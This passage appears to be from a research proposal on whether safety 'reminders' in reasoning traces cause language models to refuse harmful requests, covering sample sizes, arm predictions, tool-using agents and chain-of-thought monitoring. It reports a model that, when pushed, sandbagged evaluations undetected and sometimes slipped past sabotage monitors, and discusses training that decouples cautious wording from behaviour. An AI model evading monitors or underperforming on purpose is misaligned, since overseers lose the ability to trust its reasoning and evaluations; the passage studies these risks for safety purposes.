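| Requests | Answers per request | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 20 points |
| 100 | 4 | 11 points |
| 400 | 1 | 10 points |

Detecting a 10-point effect takes about 130 requests with four answers each. The study starts with 500 because many prefixes may be locked. About three quarters of the stance changes that Ri and colleagues found were in locked prefixes. If three quarters of all prefixes are locked too, 500 requests leave about 125 open prefixes at each position, and some of those will yield no reminders. A pilot would show whether the study needs more than 500 requests.

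The researchers can estimate the uncertainty with a bootstrap. They draw 500 requests at random from the original 500, allowing repeats, keep all the answers to each one, and recalculate the effect. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the 95% confidence interval. Drawing individual answers instead of requests would make the interval far too narrow.

Scoring errors further increase the number of answers needed. With a guard as accurate as the one Yang and colleagues checked, a true change of 10 points would appear as 7.2 points, so the experiment would need about 750 independent answers instead of 390.

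Showing that the phrases have no effect also takes a large sample. With 390 independent answers per arm and a refusal rate near 50%, the 95% interval around a measured difference of zero runs from −7 to +7 percentage points. Narrowing it to ±5 points takes about 770 answers per arm.

### What each view predicts

The table gives predictions for finished answers to harmful requests. Each prediction is relative to the arm that uses another sentence the model wrote from the same prefix, so the table has no row for that arm. The views do not include exact numbers, and the cells for untested arms are inferences from each group's argument.

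| Arm | Reminders steer the model | The decision comes first | Trace and hidden states share the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reminder | Clearly more refusals, even after harmful planning has begun | Little change, except perhaps at the very start | More refusals in open prefixes, few in locked ones |
| Handwritten question | More refusals, perhaps fewer than after the model's own reminder | Little change, or more refusals of harmless requests too | More refusals in open prefixes |
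| Question and instruction | More refusals, mainly of harmful requests | More refusals of harmful and harmless requests alike | More refusals, even in some locked prefixes |
| Neutral pause | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| No reminders | Clearly fewer refusals, including in prefixes locked towards refusal | Little change | Somewhat fewer refusals, with many remaining |
| Results that would count against the view | The model's own reminder has no more effect than a neutral pause in open prefixes | Reminders have large effects after the first fifth of the trace, or refusals collapse without them | Reminders have the same effect however strongly the hidden states favour refusal |

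All three views predict little from the neutral pause, so it serves as a control and can't decide between them.

The harmless requests let the researchers calculate d′ for each arm and see whether reminders help the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones or only lower its threshold for refusing. Even a lower threshold would count as steering in the narrow sense that the words changed the outcome.

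The view that the trace and hidden states both contribute to refusal is the hardest to refute, since almost any moderate effect fits it. The researchers could make it easier to refute by repeating the arms with and without reminders while steering the hidden states slightly against refusal. If each signal can partly make up for the other, removing reminders should overturn more refusals once steering has weakened the hidden signal. If it overturns the same number with and without steering, the two signals probably don't make up for each other.

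If the handwritten question made the model refuse more harmful requests but the model's own reminders had no effect, developers would have good reason to insert questions. However, people reading ordinary traces could not treat the reminders in them as reassurance.

### Larger models and other mixtures of requests

A clear result on 8B models might not hold for larger ones. The models in *REACT* and most of those that Kim and colleagues tested learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They may have copied phrases like "Wait, is this harmful?" as style, without the process that made those phrases useful in R1, if they were useful there. The study should therefore include a model that developed its reasoning through reinforcement learning. Macar and colleagues resampled traces from DeepSeek-R1 and from models with 235 billion parameters or more, so the main obstacle to testing larger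 models is cost.

The average effect also depends on which requests the researchers choose. Suppose a reminder adds 20 percentage points to the refusal rate in open prefixes and 1 point in locked ones. The average is about 6 points if a quarter of the prefixes are open, but about 2 points on a set of blatant requests where only one prefix in 20 is open. Two groups could publish different averages for the same model behaviour, which is a good reason to report the two kinds of prefix separately.

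The design covers only single requests, but people can also spread a harmful aim over several messages. A reminder may be less effective after the model has already helped, because its earlier answers are in the context. A reminder in one turn might also affect later turns if the developer leaves old traces in the context.

### Agents that use tools

An agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by sending emails or running code. It makes many decisions in a task, and harm may come from a combination of steps that each look acceptable. There may also be no harmful request to refuse, as in the blackmail scenario, where nobody asked the model to threaten anyone.

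Reasoning text influences what at least some agents do. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers paired the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another decision that had led to a different action. They tested 396 such pairs, using roughly the first 10%, 50% or 90% of the borrowed reasoning before forcing the agent to act. On average, the agent gave a probability of 60% to 67% to the action that matched the borrowed reasoning and 13% to 17% to the action that matched its prompt.

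This is strong evidence that reasoning text can outweigh a prompt, even when the text comes from the first tenth of a trace. It is much weaker evidence about reminders, because a borrowed trace can contain facts, a plan and the name of an action, while a reminder contains one question.

To adapt the experiment to agents, researchers would have to run each continuation to the end of the task in a copy of the same environment. They would then score what the agent did, since an agent can write a refusal after it has already sent a harmful email. This takes far more work than scoring a single answer. Reminders could also fail in a new way, because an agent that pauses over one harmful step may reach the same result by another route.

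### Closed models and the state of trace monitoring

Outsiders cannot run this experiment on most leading commercial models. Yang and colleagues point out that developers of proprietary models do not release unaltered reasoning traces, which rules out an evaluation like theirs. A summary of a trace is not enough, because researchers need the exact prefix to sample another sentence from it. The developers have the original traces and could run the experiment themselves.

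AI developers have a practical reason to want the answer, because they use traces to look for misbehaviour. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, the company monitors full records of the model's internal use, including its chains of thought. It also monitors all external use that involves tools.

The same document reports that Astra is harder to monitor through its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. Forkast, a news site, reports chain-of-thought control scores of 16.1% for Sol and 60.9% for Astra.

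These findings come mostly from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors. OpenAI found no evidence of messages hidden inside ordinary-looking reasoning, and in its evaluations Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. A model can therefore behave better while its trace becomes a poorer guide to its behaviour. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit alignment besides reading the chain of thought.

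This makes the result from an 8B model a weak basis for interpreting Astra's traces, because a model with more control over its reasoning text can more easily write a reminder unrelated to its decision, or leave one out when it has detected a danger. None of this shows whether reminders affect refusals in Astra.

Changes in architecture could make the problem worse, because resampling a sentence can't show what the important reasoning does if that reasoning no longer appears as sentences. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed by OpenAI's use of looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly, in Astra. They were less worried about Astra's own traces than about other companies extending the technique until models reason in a form that people can't read at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, urged the company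 to lead work on an industry standard for monitorable reasoning.

### What happens when training rewards caution

If reminders did cause models to refuse harmful requests, developers might be tempted to reward models for writing them. That could make reminders useless for predicting what a model will do.

Suppose half of a model's traces on difficult requests end in refusal, and reminders appear in 60% of those traces and 20% of the traces that end in compliance. A trace with a reminder then ends in refusal 75% of the time. Now suppose the developer rewards cautious wording, and reminders come to appear in 95% of the refusing traces and 90% of the complying ones. A trace with a reminder now ends in refusal only 51% of the time, even though the model still refuses half of the requests.

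Training could also change the causal effect of these phrases. A model that has learned to write "Wait, could this hurt someone?" in every trace may also learn to ignore the question. Rewarding only traces that end in the right answer would reduce this problem but not remove it, because the model could earn the reward by adding a reminder to decisions it would have made anyway. Conversely, if developers penalise traces that mention harm, a model might stop writing down its concerns but still act on them.

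A more promising reward would depend on how the reminder changes the model's answers. The developer could sample answers with and without the reminder, and reward the model only when the reminder makes refusal more likely on harmful requests and no more likely on harmless ones. The developer would still need to rerun the experiment after training, on requests not used in training, because the earlier result applies only to the model before training.
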